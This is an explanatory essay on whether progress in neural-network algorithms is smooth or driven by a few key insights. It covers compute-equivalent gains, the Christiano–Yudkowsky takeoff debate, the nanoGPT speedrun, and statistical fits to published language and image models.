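# Is progress in neural network algorithms steady, or does it depend on human insight? How to judge the evidence

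## What is being asked, and the terms needed to answer it

Algorithmic progress in neural networks is the fall over time in the computation needed to train a network to a fixed level of performance. Better designs, training recipes and choices of network size all contribute. The fall appears to have been steep. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) starts from an earlier estimate that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient in this sense between 2012 and 2023.

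Researchers disagree about where gains in neural network algorithms come from, and forecasts depend on the answer. If improvements arrive at a steady rate, a forecaster can extrapolate the past trend. If two or three discoveries account for most of the gain, that trend is a poor guide to the next decade. If old discoveries yield larger gains as training runs grow, a shortage of chips or electricity would slow algorithmic progress too, as Gundlach and colleagues point out.

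### Training, compute and loss

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Training means finding good values for them. To train a language model, a computer runs text through the network and compares its prediction of each next word fragment, or token, with the token that actually follows. The computer then calculates how a slight change in each parameter would affect the error, and adjusts each one a little in the direction that reduces it. It repeats this process over billions or trillions of tokens. A network's architecture is the set of operations it performs and how they connect.

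Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in this process, measured in FLOP. For a network with N parameters trained on D tokens of text, a standard approximation is C ≈ 6ND. Making the prediction takes about two operations per parameter per token, and working out the adjustments takes about four more. A network with one billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens therefore takes around 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A faster chip does these operations sooner and more cheaply but doesn't change their number, so researchers can discuss algorithms and hardware separately.

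The usual measure of performance is loss, the average error on text that was not in the network's training data. For each token, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the correct token. A probability of 10 per cent gives a loss of 2.3 and a probability of 5 per cent gives 3.0, so a lower loss is better. Loss never reaches zero, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The irreducible loss is the part that no amount of training removes.

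A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss to the resources used. The simplest form is L = E + A × C^(−α), where L is the loss, E is the irreducible loss, C is the training compute, and A and α are fitted constants. If we plot the reducible loss, L − E, against compute with both axes on a logarithmic scale, we get a straight line with slope −α, so every tenfold increase in compute cuts the reducible loss by the same percentage. Gundlach and colleagues took E to be 1.9 and found an α of 0.093 for their Transformers, which means that ten times the compute removes about 19 per cent of the reducible loss. Halving it takes roughly 1,700 times the compute. Because scaling reduces loss so slowly, a method that reaches the same loss with less compute is very valuable.

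### Three architectures

The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, was a standard design for language modelling before 2017. It processes text in order, one token at a time, and after each token it updates a fixed-size block of numbers that serves as its memory. Trainable components called gates control how much of the old memory stays, how much of the new token is added, and how much of the memory affects the output. A detail from early in a passage can affect a later prediction only if it remains in memory through every update in between. Each step also depends on the result of the previous one, so training cannot spread the steps of one passage across many processors.

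The Transformer, which a team at Google published in 2017, drops the running memory. For each token, an operation called attention computes a relevance score against every earlier token in the passage, turns the scores into weights, and takes a weighted mixture of the information at those positions. A word 500 tokens back is one step away instead of 500, and during training the computer can process all positions at once. Nearly all large language models since then are based on this design.

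Mixture-of-experts is a modification of the Transformer. An ordinary, or "dense", Transformer uses all its parameters on every token. A mixture-of-experts network replaces some layers with many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small router that sends each token to only a few of them. This lets the network have far more parameters with hardly any more computation per token.

### Compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

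Suppose an older method needs 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP to reach a loss of 3.0 and a newer one needs 10²⁰. The newer method has a compute-equivalent gain of 4. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the study behind the figure of 22,000, uses this definition, under which an innovation that halves the compute needed for a given loss has a gain of 2. The same comparison gives the newer run an effective compute of 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, the amount the older method would have needed to match it, though the run used only 10²⁰. Both numbers are defined only relative to the older method, which is called the reference algorithm.

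On the logarithmic graph, the gain is the horizontal distance between two lines. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in the field, draws the simplest case, in which the new line is parallel to the old one and shifted to the left. The gain is then the same for small and large training runs, and the innovation is called scale-invariant. The new line may also be steeper, in which case the gain varies with compute. Gundlach and colleagues therefore treat the gain as a function of compute, f(C), such that the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. If f changes with C, the innovation is scale-dependent.

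When the two lines have different slopes, the gain depends on compute. If the old line has exponent α, the new one has exponent β, and both have the same irreducible loss, then the compute the old method needs to match the new method's loss is proportional to the new method's compute raised to the power β/α. The gain is the old method's compute divided by the new method's, so it is proportional to the new method's compute raised to the power β/α − 1. If the new line is 10 per cent steeper, that power is 0.1, and the gain doubles whenever the new method's compute rises a thousandfold. A gain of 4 at 10²⁰ FLOP, for example, becomes 8 at 10²³. Estimates of the gain from the Transformer, the case most in dispute, run from about 7 in *Algorithmic progress in language models* to several hundred when Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to the training budgets of 2023.

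### Many small improvements, or a few key insights

In 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both research the risks of advanced AI, debated two of the main views on algorithmic progress in a long text conversation. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, published the first exchange on 22 November (MIRI, 2021). They disagreed about "takeoff", meaning whether AI will transform the world over several years or almost at once. Each based his position on a view of how technical progress happens, which is the part of the debate relevant to algorithms.

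Christiano made the gradualist case in a 2018 essay, "Takeoff Speeds". Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes him as the successor to the economist Robin Hanson, who had argued against Yudkowsky in 2008. Christiano starts from the claim that before anyone builds an extremely capable system, someone will have built a slightly worse one that was already worth building. He argues that large jumps are rare where many well-funded teams are trying to improve the same measure, because they have already made the easy improvements. Jumps happen where few people were trying, and he sees AlphaGo, DeepMind's program that beat leading human players at Go, as a case of a large laboratory entering a field previously led by individual programmers.

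All of this is consistent with people having ideas. Christiano expected researchers at Google to keep finding architecture changes that cut training time by half, and he regarded that as normal. He said the Transformer helped significantly on the tasks of its day but was not a huge jump compared with larger models and other continuing improvements.

Yudkowsky rejected the inference that a slightly worse precursor must have had only slightly less effect. A system with nineteen of twenty critical insights need not have 95 per cent of the ability of a system with all twenty. His main example was evolution. Chimpanzees share nearly all of the human brain's design but have nothing like the human effect on the world, so a small change in design can produce a large gain in capability. He also cited the first nuclear pile, because a chain reaction dies out just below a certain threshold and grows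 just above it. His examples from AI were AlphaGo, the protein-folding system AlphaFold 2, and the Transformer, which he saw as the key to text prediction.

He also doubted the premise about crowded fields. He argued that important inventions often come from areas with too little investment for two teams to overlap, even when the surrounding field is well funded. For example, he said, nobody else with the same resources was trying to build a system just like AlphaGo. He granted that some competitive industries advance through many tiny innovations, and that AI might turn out to be one of them, but he objected to treating this as the default.

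To settle the disagreement, Christiano proposed, in effect, the measure defined above, which tracks how fast the compute required for a given task falls. Yudkowsky replied that this would be "a cool thing to measure" but was not obviously relevant to anything important, so he never committed himself to a jagged efficiency curve. In a later conversation he sketched a scenario in which the decisive paper looks like only a 20 per cent improvement but lets a different kind of learning work for the first time. A smooth curve for required compute therefore supports Christiano's view but is only mild evidence against Yudkowsky's, because the jumps he expects are mostly in what systems can do.

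The same gap appeared in the comments on the exchange. Matthew Barnett charted the error of successive language models on a standard test and judged that GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, had arrived one or two years ahead of trend. Gwern Branwen answered that nobody had been able to predict GPT-3's new abilities from that chart, which can be true even if Barnett was right about the trend.

In November 2021, while he and Christiano were still talking, Yudkowsky pointed to EfficientZero, a system that learned Atari games from only 100,000 frames of play. He said that, if the reports held up, it would falsify Christiano's view of current AI. Branwen then estimated that the closest predecessor would have needed about four times as many frames. Christiano guessed that the two preceding steps in the field had been worth factors of about four and two, which would make another factor of four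 unremarkable, and DeepMind soon published a broadly similar result. The jump looked smaller on closer examination, and Yudkowsky conceded the point. This is weak evidence, because it is a single case, it measures frames of experience rather than FLOP, and Yudkowsky's view had allowed for a large jump without requiring one.

### Old ideas that pay more each year

A third explanation, which came later, is that growth in compute alone produces measured algorithmic progress if a method's gain rises with scale. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. In the example above, with a line 10 per cent steeper, that growth raises the gain by about 15 per cent a year without any new invention.

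Gundlach and colleagues argue that something like this happened. They ran experiments on small networks, extrapolated well beyond the compute they had tested, and attributed most of the gain up to 2023 to two scale-dependent changes: the move from the LSTM to the Transformer, and a better balance between network size and the amount of training text. They describe progress as "more punctuated than smooth". Their view is close to Yudkowsky's on the number of important inventions. They can agree with Christiano on the shape of the curve, but they attribute it to budgets, while he attributes it to a crowd of researchers.

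The three views lead to different, checkable expectations. The table gives them in a sharper form than the views' defenders sometimes did.

| What to check | Many small improvements | Rare insights | Growing compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute needed for a fixed, modest target | Falls every year | Falls in steps | Falls when the new method arrives, then hardly at all |
| Gain of the newest models over an old reference method | Rises steadily | Rises in steps | Rises steadily while training runs grow |
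| Sizes of individual gains | Many, none dominant | A few dominate | A few dominate, mainly at large scale |
| Effect if training compute stops growing | Small, if research continues | None in particular | Progress slows sharply |

The top row is perhaps the most useful. A fixed, modest target keeps the comparison at one level of performance, so the gain from a scale-dependent method cannot grow each year. If the compute needed to reach such a target has kept falling long after the last big change of architecture, growing budgets cannot fully explain the progress.

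### Why "smooth" and "insight-driven" are not opposites

The smoothness of progress is evidence about how many discoveries there are and how large each one is, but not about how much thought they took. Suppose discoveries arrive at random, 20 a year on average, and each cuts the required compute by a factor of 1.05. Nobody can predict any one of them, and each may need a clever person. Yet together they cut the required compute about 2.7-fold a year, and over a decade the logarithm of the total reduction will typically stray only about 7 per cent from its expected value. If the same average progress came instead from one discovery every five years on average, each cutting compute by a factor of about 130, the typical deviation over a decade would be about 70 per cent, and there would be a 13 or 14 per cent chance of no progress in ten years.

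A smooth curve can also come from a single discovery, as the steeper line shows. Gundlach and colleagues use two reference algorithms to measure progress across the same series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, each with more training compute than the last. The compute-equivalent gain grows by about 63 per cent a year when measured against the LSTM, but stays at a constant factor of 2, with zero growth, when measured against a dense Transformer.

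Asking whether progress is steady or depends on human insight therefore mixes three questions, and each needs its own kind of evidence:

1. Is the total smooth?
2. Are the parts equal in size?
3. Could other people, or an automated search, have found the parts?

A time series can show total progress once researchers have fixed the measure and the reference algorithm, but it can't show how much each innovation contributed, because many small steps and one scale-dependent change can produce the same trend. To find each contribution, researchers have to remove innovations from a network one at a time and measure the effect of each removal at more than one scale.

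Whether others could have found the same advance is a question about history and counterfactuals, and the size of the gain is a poor guide to the answer. Several teams may have been close to a large gain, as DeepMind was close behind EfficientZero, while a small gain may have started a line of research that nobody else was looking for. Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed over such a case, an early technique for training deep networks that used restricted Boltzmann machines. Yudkowsky thought the technique would barely show on a graph of performance but had set people thinking about what makes a deep network trainable, and that later results depended on what followed. Christiano thought it was historically unimportant. No efficiency curve can settle this, because they disagree about what researchers would have done without the technique.

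## Measuring progress against a fixed target

The simplest way to draw an efficiency curve is to pick one score on one test, record the least training compute that reaches it each year, and read the rate from the slope. If that compute falls from C₀ to C₁ over t years, efficiency grows by a factor of (C₀/C₁)^(1/t) a year and doubles every t / log₂(C₀/C₁) years. This method doesn't require fitting a scaling law or guessing how an old design would behave at a size no one trained. But the measured rate depends a great deal on the score chosen.

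### Image recognition, 2012 to 2019

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) was the first study of this kind for neural networks. Its target was the accuracy of Hernandez and Brown's copy of AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the modern wave of interest in the field. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the copy put the right label among its top five guesses 79.1 per cent of the time. They trained open-source versions of later networks on the same photographs and counted how many passes through the training set each one needed to match that figure. They then calculated the compute by multiplying the number of passes by the number of images and the operations per image. AlexNet took 90 passes, while EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, took four and used about half the operations per image, which reduced the compute by a factor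 of 44.

A 44-fold gain in efficiency over seven years is about 5.5 doublings (log₂ 44 ≈ 5.5). Efficiency therefore doubled every 15 to 16 months, or grew 1.7-fold a year. Moore's law, the rule of thumb for chips, would have given an 11-fold gain over the same period.

Only five networks lowered the record:

| Network | Published | Total reduction since AlexNet | Gain over the previous record |
|---|---|---|---|
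| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 4.3× | 4.3× |
| MobileNet v1 | 2017 | 11× | 2.6× |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 2017 | 21× | 1.9× |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 25× | 1.2× |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 44× | 1.8× |

On a logarithmic scale, GoogLeNet and MobileNet account for nearly two-thirds of the gain, and no network beat GoogLeNet for more than two years. ResNet appeared during that time and introduced residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output and make very deep networks trainable. ResNet-50 needed almost twice GoogLeNet's compute to match AlexNet, so it set no record, though it went on to reach an accuracy of 92.9 per cent. ShuffleNet and EfficientNet both contain residual connections, and Hernandez and Brown list them among the likely causes of the 44-fold gain. The benefit of residual connections therefore appears on the curve about a year and a half after they were introduced.

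Some of the measured gain required no new ideas. When Hernandez and Brown shrank a ResNet-50 to a size better suited to AlexNet's modest accuracy, it reached that target with 2.1 times less compute. Lowering the learning rate more smoothly during training, a change they describe as arguably minimal, often improved a network's measured efficiency by a factor of two to four without meaningfully changing its final accuracy.

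Small changes in the target also affect the measured gain. AlexNet reached 78.8 per cent after 62 passes and took another 28 to gain the last 0.3 of a point. If its makers had stopped at 62, the gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. Hernandez and Brown also tried a much harder target, ResNet-50's 92.9 per cent, and were surprised to find nearly the same doubling time, 17 months.

That check is weaker than it looks. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* objects that easy thresholds make algorithms look unimportant, because old networks can reach them with a little more compute, while hard thresholds make algorithms seem to explain almost everything, because an old network might need an arbitrary amount of compute. AlexNet was levelling off near 79 per cent, so perhaps no amount of training would take it to 92.9. Hernandez and Brown avoided the problem by using ResNet as a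 new starting point. Their two doubling times therefore cover different periods and starting designs, so they don't show whether the gain over one old design is the same at both levels.

Progress in translation was much faster. In 2017, the Transformer matched Seq2Seq, a 2014 system, with 61 times less compute, which means efficiency doubled every six months on average. But this rate comes from only two systems, so it can't show whether the gain came in one jump or many small steps.

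### One language-model target, 2024 to 2026

The nanoGPT speedrun has far more data points. On 28 May 2024, the researcher Andrej Karpathy and his collaborators trained a copy of the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, to a loss of 3.28 on a collection of web text called FineWeb. The run took the equivalent of 45 minutes on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Keller Jordan then started a public contest to beat that time. The rules in *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) fix the chips, the loss and the stream of training text, but let entrants change nearly everything else. Entrants must repeat their runs often enough to rule out luck at the 1 per cent level.

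The contest measures training time rather than operations, but the two have fallen together. By early 2025 the record was three minutes, a 15-fold speedup, and the winning recipe needed 0.73 billion tokens, compared with 10 billion for Karpathy's. By the approximation C ≈ 6ND, training compute had fallen nearly 14-fold, from about 7 × 10¹⁸ to 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) estimated that everything other than a lower operation count contributed a factor of only about 1.1 over the whole contest.

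METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, counted 77 records up to March 2026. The record time was then 1.43 minutes, 31 times faster than at the start. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* reports a later METR count of 82 steps and a 33-fold gain. In June 2026, Wang (2026) announced a run of 77.34 seconds, down from the previous best of 79.7 seconds, which brings the total speedup to about 35-fold.

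Jordan's table gives the date, time and content of each of the first 21 records. These were the five largest steps:

| Date | Minutes | Speed-up | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 June 2024 | 45 → 31.4 | 1.43× | Tuned learning rate; rotary embeddings, a better way to encode each token's position |
| 4 October 2024 | 31.4 → 24.9 | 1.26× | Muon, a new optimizer (the rule that turns calculated errors into parameter adjustments) |
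| 14 October 2024 | 22.3 → 15.2 | 1.47× | Four changes at once, among them a different activation function and a new starting point for some layers |
| 6 November 2024 | 10.8 → 8.2 | 1.32× | Extra connections that skip layers, plus two adjustments to training and output |
| 19 November 2024 | 7.2 → 5.03 | 1.43× | FlexAttention, a newly released software tool for attention over long passages |

The median speed-up in those first 20 steps was a factor of 1.09. Steps have since become much smaller. The 56 records set between January 2025 and March 2026 together roughly halved the record time, an average of 1.3 per cent each, so the median over the whole log is probably between 1 and 2 per cent.

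METR's analyst used an AI coding tool to help sort every record by depth and origin. The analyst's example of a "breakthrough", meaning a new research contribution that others adopted widely, is Muon, which two large Chinese models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, later used. Yet Muon ranks only fifth by size, behind a step that METR describes as essentially migrating to somebody else's library. On METR's count, shallow and moderate changes together produced a factor of 21 out of the 31. Split by origin, techniques that contestants imported directly gave a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing work gave 3.0, and ideas born in the contest gave 1.6. The sorting depends on one analyst's judgement, but the pattern would hold even if a fair number of records were misclassified.

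The pace was uneven. The NanoGPT speedrun record fell 15-fold in eight months, then stayed near three minutes until July 2025, by which time at least one onlooker thought there was nothing left to improve. Over the next three months it fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, written by the contestant responsible for most of that drop, lists 16 changes that each saved an estimated half a second to four seconds. The contestant did not work in AI, had been looking at language models in spare time for six months, and recommends testing many ideas over trying to think of good ones.

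From the start of the contest to March 2026, the record time fell about 6.5-fold a year. But the contestants started with a 2019 design, and METR found that most of the first 20 records came from catching up with published research, so they adopted several years of other people's advances in a few months. Gundlach spreads the gain over the seven years since GPT-2 and gets 1.6-fold a year. That is the better estimate for the field, and it's close to the 1.7-fold a year for image recognition.

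Both targets are small, and people tune for them. Jordan concedes that some of the winning tricks, especially those that impose extra structure on the network, are unlikely to work in larger models. He scaled the October 2024 recipe up to 1.5 billion parameters, where it matched the full-sized GPT-2 on a test of everyday reasoning for $233, against $576 for Karpathy's recipe. Gundlach likewise finds similar gains at both sizes, slightly larger in the small one. (A later Karpathy project, nanochat, matches the full GPT-2 for about 1/600 of what OpenAI paid in 2019, according to Willison (2026), but cheaper chips and better data account for some of that.) A model of 1.5 billion parameters is still tiny by current standards, so these results don't show whether the gains carry over to the much larger systems that forecasters care about.

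### Catching up with the best language models

In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (December 2025), Aaron Scher of MIRI applied the same procedure to recent commercial models and found rates ten or more times higher. He defines "catch-up" progress as the fall in the compute needed to match a capability once someone has reached it. He distinguishes this from progress at the frontier, which is harder to measure because it depends on what older methods would have achieved with far more compute.

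Scher took estimates of training compute from Epoch AI and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each score from 5 to 65, in steps of five, he kept only the models that reached it with less compute than any model before them, and fitted a straight line through the logarithm of their compute against release date. Here are some of his lines:

| Score to reach | Models on the line | Period | Fall in compute per year |
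|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | March 2023 – April 2024 | 70× |
| 20 | 8 | March 2023 – July 2025 | 8.6× |
| 25 | 7 | July 2024 – July 2025 | 210× |
| 40 | 6 | January – September 2025 | 16.5× |
| 45 | 6 | February – September 2025 | 30,000× |
| 50 | 2 | August – September 2025 | 2.1× |

The median slope is 16-fold a year. A mean of the logarithms, with weights Scher chose by judgement, gives 57-fold, which he rounds to 60 in the title. After taking other evidence into account, he gave a best guess of 20-fold, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200.

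Compute needs appear to fall 16-fold a year at a score of 40, 30,000-fold at 45 and twofold at 50, which is hard to believe. The figure for 45 is so large because it annualises a drop of about 330-fold over less than seven months. That period begins with the release of xAI's Grok 3, which used an enormous amount of compute. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with roughly a tenth as much compute, by Epoch AI's estimates. As Scher says, nobody made a tenfold algorithmic improvement that week. The figure for 50 comes from only two models, released five weeks apart.

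He tested how much single models matter by removing each one in turn and redrawing the line. For a score of 10, the annual rate ranged from 1.15-fold to ten million-fold. The rates for most other scores changed much less, and the rate for 45 stayed above 3,000-fold, so he concluded that outliers were not the main reason for the fast overall rate. Epoch AI is more wary. It thinks the median across lines can still be informative, but that results like the 30,000 undermine trust in the approach.

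The selection is also biased, because it picks the model with the least compute at each score, so any model whose compute has been badly underestimated becomes the new record. An early version of Scher's analysis estimated progress at about 200-fold a year, largely because of a few wrong database entries, which he then corrected. Overestimates have little effect on the result unless they belong to the first model on a line.

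In the comments, one reader argued that two wasteful models, Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, were producing the result. Scher removed both and got a weighted mean of 44-fold and an unchanged median of 16-fold, and the reader withdrew the claim. The reader's other objections are harder to answer:

- Developers increasingly tune models to the benchmarks in the index, and test questions leak into training data. One line depends heavily on EXAONE 4.0, a model with just 1.2 billion parameters whose high score neither of them explained.
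- Newer "reasoning" models write out long chains of working before they answer, so they replace training compute with compute at the time of use. In Scher's own spot check, a Qwen model beat one from the same company released seven and a half months earlier with 11 times less training compute, but it wrote about seven times as much text to do so.

Distillation complicates the measurement further, because a developer can train a small model on the outputs of a large one without counting the large model's training towards the small model's compute total. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early example that kept 97 per cent of the larger model's capability for 3 per cent of the compute. Scher includes such models on purpose. This is reasonable for estimating how soon a less wealthy group could match today's best system, but misleading as a measure of better algorithms, since the small model could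 not exist without the large one.

Scher and the reader ended with similar views. Both thought 3-fold a year was too low an estimate of catch-up progress. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had scored 65.9 on the index with about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher predicted that by 29 September 2026 some model would reach 65 with a twentieth of that compute, and the reader predicted about a thirteenth. That date has passed, but judging the forecasts fairly requires the index as it stood in 2025, and Scher expected its contents to change.

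I would put most weight on what each exercise holds constant. The speedrun holds constant the text, the loss and roughly the size of the network, and it shows progress of 1.6-fold a year.

Scher's procedure allows the data, model size, teacher models and inference compute to vary, and its estimate is at least ten times as large. The two estimates differ mostly because they use different definitions of progress.

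### What a fixed target shows about smoothness

Records can only improve, and a chart of them omits failed attempts, so it looks orderly even when the research behind it is not. According to The Decoder, METR interviewed two of the most active speedrunners and estimated that each 1 per cent gain in speed took roughly 16 hours of human effort, most of it spent on ideas that did not work. Averaging across problems also hides unevenness. Hernandez and Brown describe a benchmark of 1,892 optimisation problems on which commercial software doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years, and they attribute part of that regularity to the mix of many problems of varying difficulty. Progress on a single target is not averaged in this way, so it is a better place to look for jumps.

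No step at the speedrun's scale reached a factor of 1.5, which fits Christiano's picture of many modest improvements. But the gains were far from equal. On a logarithmic scale, the five steps in the table above supply just under half of the 31-fold total, and the other 71 supply the rest. Gundlach found that most records in a parallel contest with a larger model were also modest, but takes the pattern as support for the view that a few great algorithms matter most. The speedrun results can't show which reading is right, because the speedrun began with a Transformer and so left out the biggest change of architecture in the period.

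The fixed-target evidence is more useful against the idea that growing compute budgets explain all progress. The target and the network size stayed the same, yet the compute required kept falling long after the Transformer arrived, so scale-dependent gains cannot explain all of the progress. They may still explain a large part of it. The fixed-target rate of 1.6-fold a year is well below the roughly 3-fold that *Algorithmic progress in language models* found across published models, and gains that grow with scale could account for much of the difference.

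Measuring progress against a fixed target tells us least about the kind of jump Yudkowsky describes, because measurement starts only after somebody has reached the score. The 44-fold figure therefore excludes whatever AlexNet itself contributed in 2012. Hernandez and Brown suspect that most progress comes from such first achievements. They suggest that scaling up DQN, an earlier game-playing system, to AlphaGo's level could easily have taken a thousand times the compute or more.

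We also can't tell from the slope why the ideas came when they did. A commenter on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argues that if the price of compute had stayed constant, most of the clever innovations would never have happened, because researchers find them by trial and error and could not have afforded the trials. In the speedrun, for example, once the record had fallen from 45 minutes to three, a contestant could test fifteen ideas in the time one took at the start.

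## Fitting a trend to hundreds of published models

Fixed-target studies use only the few models that set records. Researchers have published hundreds of others, and a statistical fit can use them all. Ideally we would compare models of the same size, trained on the same amount of data and published a year apart, and count any difference in performance as algorithmic progress. Few such pairs exist, so researchers use a scaling law to predict how much two models should differ because of size and data alone. They can then check how the remaining difference grows with the time between the models' publication dates.

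### A scaling law with a time term

*Algorithmic progress in language models* starts from a scaling law with one error term for the number of parameters, N, and another for the size of the training set, D. It then makes both terms shrink with the calendar:

L = E + (A / N^α) × e^(−a(Y − Y₀)) + (B / D^β) × e^(−b(Y − Y₀))

Here Y is the publication date and Y₀ is a reference date. The term with N is the error from having too small a network, and the term with D is the error from having too little text.

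| Symbol | What it does | Value in the preferred fit |
|---|---|---|
| E | Irreducible loss | Zero, by assumption |
| A, B | Set the size of the two error terms at the reference date | Different for each test text |
| α | How quickly error falls as networks grow | 0.068 |
| β | How quickly error falls as training sets grow | 0.040 |
| a | How quickly the network-size term shrinks each year | 0.004 |
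| b | How quickly the training-data term shrinks each year | 0.036 |

To turn these values into a rate of progress, we calculate how much extra data would have the same effect as a year of progress. A year multiplies the data term by e^(−b), and so does enlarging the training set by a factor of e^(b/β). With the fitted values, that factor is e^0.9, or about 2.5. The same calculation for parameters gives e^(a/α), or about 1.06. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so a year of progress is equivalent to multiplying compute by 2.5 × 1.06, or about 2.6. At that rate, the compute needed for a given loss halves every 8.7 months. The published figure of 8.4 months is the median over 100 random resamplings of the data.

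The estimate of the total gain is more reliable than the estimates of its parts, a and b. Neither a nor b reliably differs from zero on its own. In resamplings where one is high, the other is low, so only their combination is stable. Anson Ho, one of the paper's two first authors, later wrote in Epoch AI's newsletter that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes moved most of the gain from data to parameters.

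### Image models

The method comes from image recognition. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, fitted a similar equation to 124 models tested on ImageNet. They predicted accuracy as the product of two S-shaped curves, one rising with compute and the other with the number of training images, and let both curves shift each year. They found that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4 to 25 months. Nearly all of the improvement came from using compute more efficiently, and the yearly gain in data efficiency was too small to distinguish from zero.

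Nine months is much shorter than the 16 months Hernandez and Brown found, though the interval includes 16. Erdil and Besiroglu attribute the difference partly to AlexNet's accuracy being an easy target. Their own figures give this limited support. They estimate a halving time of 7.7 months at 60 per cent accuracy, slightly below AlexNet's on the stricter measure they use, and 0.67 months at 88 per cent. The target clearly matters at the top of the range, but even near AlexNet's level their estimate is about half of Hernandez and Brown's. Their other explanation is that Hernandez and Brown retrained the older networks with modern software, which may have made those networks look better than they were at the time.

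They used Shapley values, a method from game theory, to divide the credit between algorithms, compute and data. The method averages each factor's contribution over every order in which the changes could have happened. Suppose better algorithms alone would cut an error rate from 40 to 20 per cent, more compute alone would cut it to 22, and both together would cut it to 10. Algorithms account for 20 of the 30 points if they come first and 12 if they come second. The average is 16, or 53 per cent of the gain. By this method, algorithms accounted for 25 to 71 per cent of the actual improvement, depending on which two models are compared. Epoch AI summarises the result as roughly 45 per cent compute, 45 per cent algorithms and 10 per cent data.

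### Language models, 2012 to 2023

For language, the team collected more than 400 models from about 200 papers and added 25 evaluations of its own. About 230 models came with the details the equation needs. The tests were two collections of Wikipedia articles and the Penn Treebank, an older collection of newspaper text. Researchers had used all three for long enough to compare old models with new ones. The team tried 15 versions of the equation, each with six strengths of penalty on large coefficients. To choose among them, it left out one model at a time and predicted that model's loss from the rest.

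The 95 per cent interval for the 8.4-month halving time runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, which corresponds to a 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold fall each year in the compute needed for a given loss. Pooling the ten best versions of the equation gives 7.8 months, with an interval of 1.5 to 17.6. The estimate also depends on how training data is counted. If D counts every token processed, including repeats, and the team drops the roughly 90 models with no record of repeats, the halving time falls to 3.5 months. If the team keeps those models and assumes each was trained on its data only once, the halving time is 9.1 months. A later calculation on updated data, which Epoch AI reports, keeps the central estimate at about 3-fold a year but widens the interval to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold. At the upper end, compute requirements would halve every two months.

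The figure of 22,000 comes from this fit, and people often attach it to the wrong period. It equals 14.4 halvings, which take 9.6 years at eight months each. The paper gives it for 2014 to 2023, because the earliest model in the data with known training compute dates from 2014. Gundlach and colleagues give the period as 2012 to 2023, the span of the whole data set. Eleven years at the same rate would give about 93,000. Spread over eleven years, 22,000 works out to 2.5-fold a year, compared with 2.8-fold for an eight-month halving.

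The paper calls the 22,000-fold gain a naive extrapolation, and no comparison in its data shows even a 10,000-fold gain. This is partly because nobody in 2014 trained a language model with an enormous amount of compute, so the old methods have no results at the scale where such a gain could appear.

Over the same period, the compute developers used grew about a million-fold, so compute contributed more than algorithms did. A Shapley calculation attributes 60 to 95 per cent of the improvement to larger networks and training sets, and 5 to 40 per cent to algorithms. Algorithms account for 41 per cent of the improvement between a 2012 network and a 2016 LSTM, but only 5 per cent between a 2018 Transformer and GPT-2 in 2019.

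The equation gives algorithms the same yearly rate throughout, so their share over a given length of time depends mainly on how fast budgets grew. The falling share is therefore not evidence that ideas were running out. The same caution applies to the image study, where algorithms were also more important in the early years.

### What the fit says about the Transformer

To measure the Transformer's contribution, the team multiplied both error terms by an extra constant for the 103 Transformers in the data, but not for the 127 other models. The best-fitting value lowers the loss by 4.6 per cent. Loss falls so slowly with scale in this fit that an older design would need about 7.2 times the compute to achieve the same reduction, with an interval of 3.3 to 45.7. On a logarithmic scale, 7.2 is about a fifth of 22,000, or nearly two years of progress at the average rate.

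Because this version of the equation multiplies by one constant, the test could find only a gain that is almost the same at every scale. Its estimate is 6.6 at 10²² FLOP and 7.2 at 10²⁵. Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of several hundred depends on the Transformer having a steeper line than the LSTM, which the equation does not allow.

The team also tried versions in which the slopes could change. When it allowed progress only through exponents that changed gradually over time, the equation predicted about as badly as one with no algorithmic progress, so the team concluded that changing slopes had mattered little. But a gradual change shared by all models poorly describes a new architecture with its own slope. A version with separate exponents for Transformers predicted nearly as well as the preferred one. The two are hard to tell apart with these data because about 80 per cent of the models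 with known compute lie between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP, a range in which quite different scaling laws look alike.

### When the biggest laboratories have the best algorithms

The equation also assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods in a given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that this can distort the estimate, because laboratories choose their compute budgets after seeing how well their methods work. If hidden differences in quality are correlated with compute, the fit attributes the effect of one to the other.

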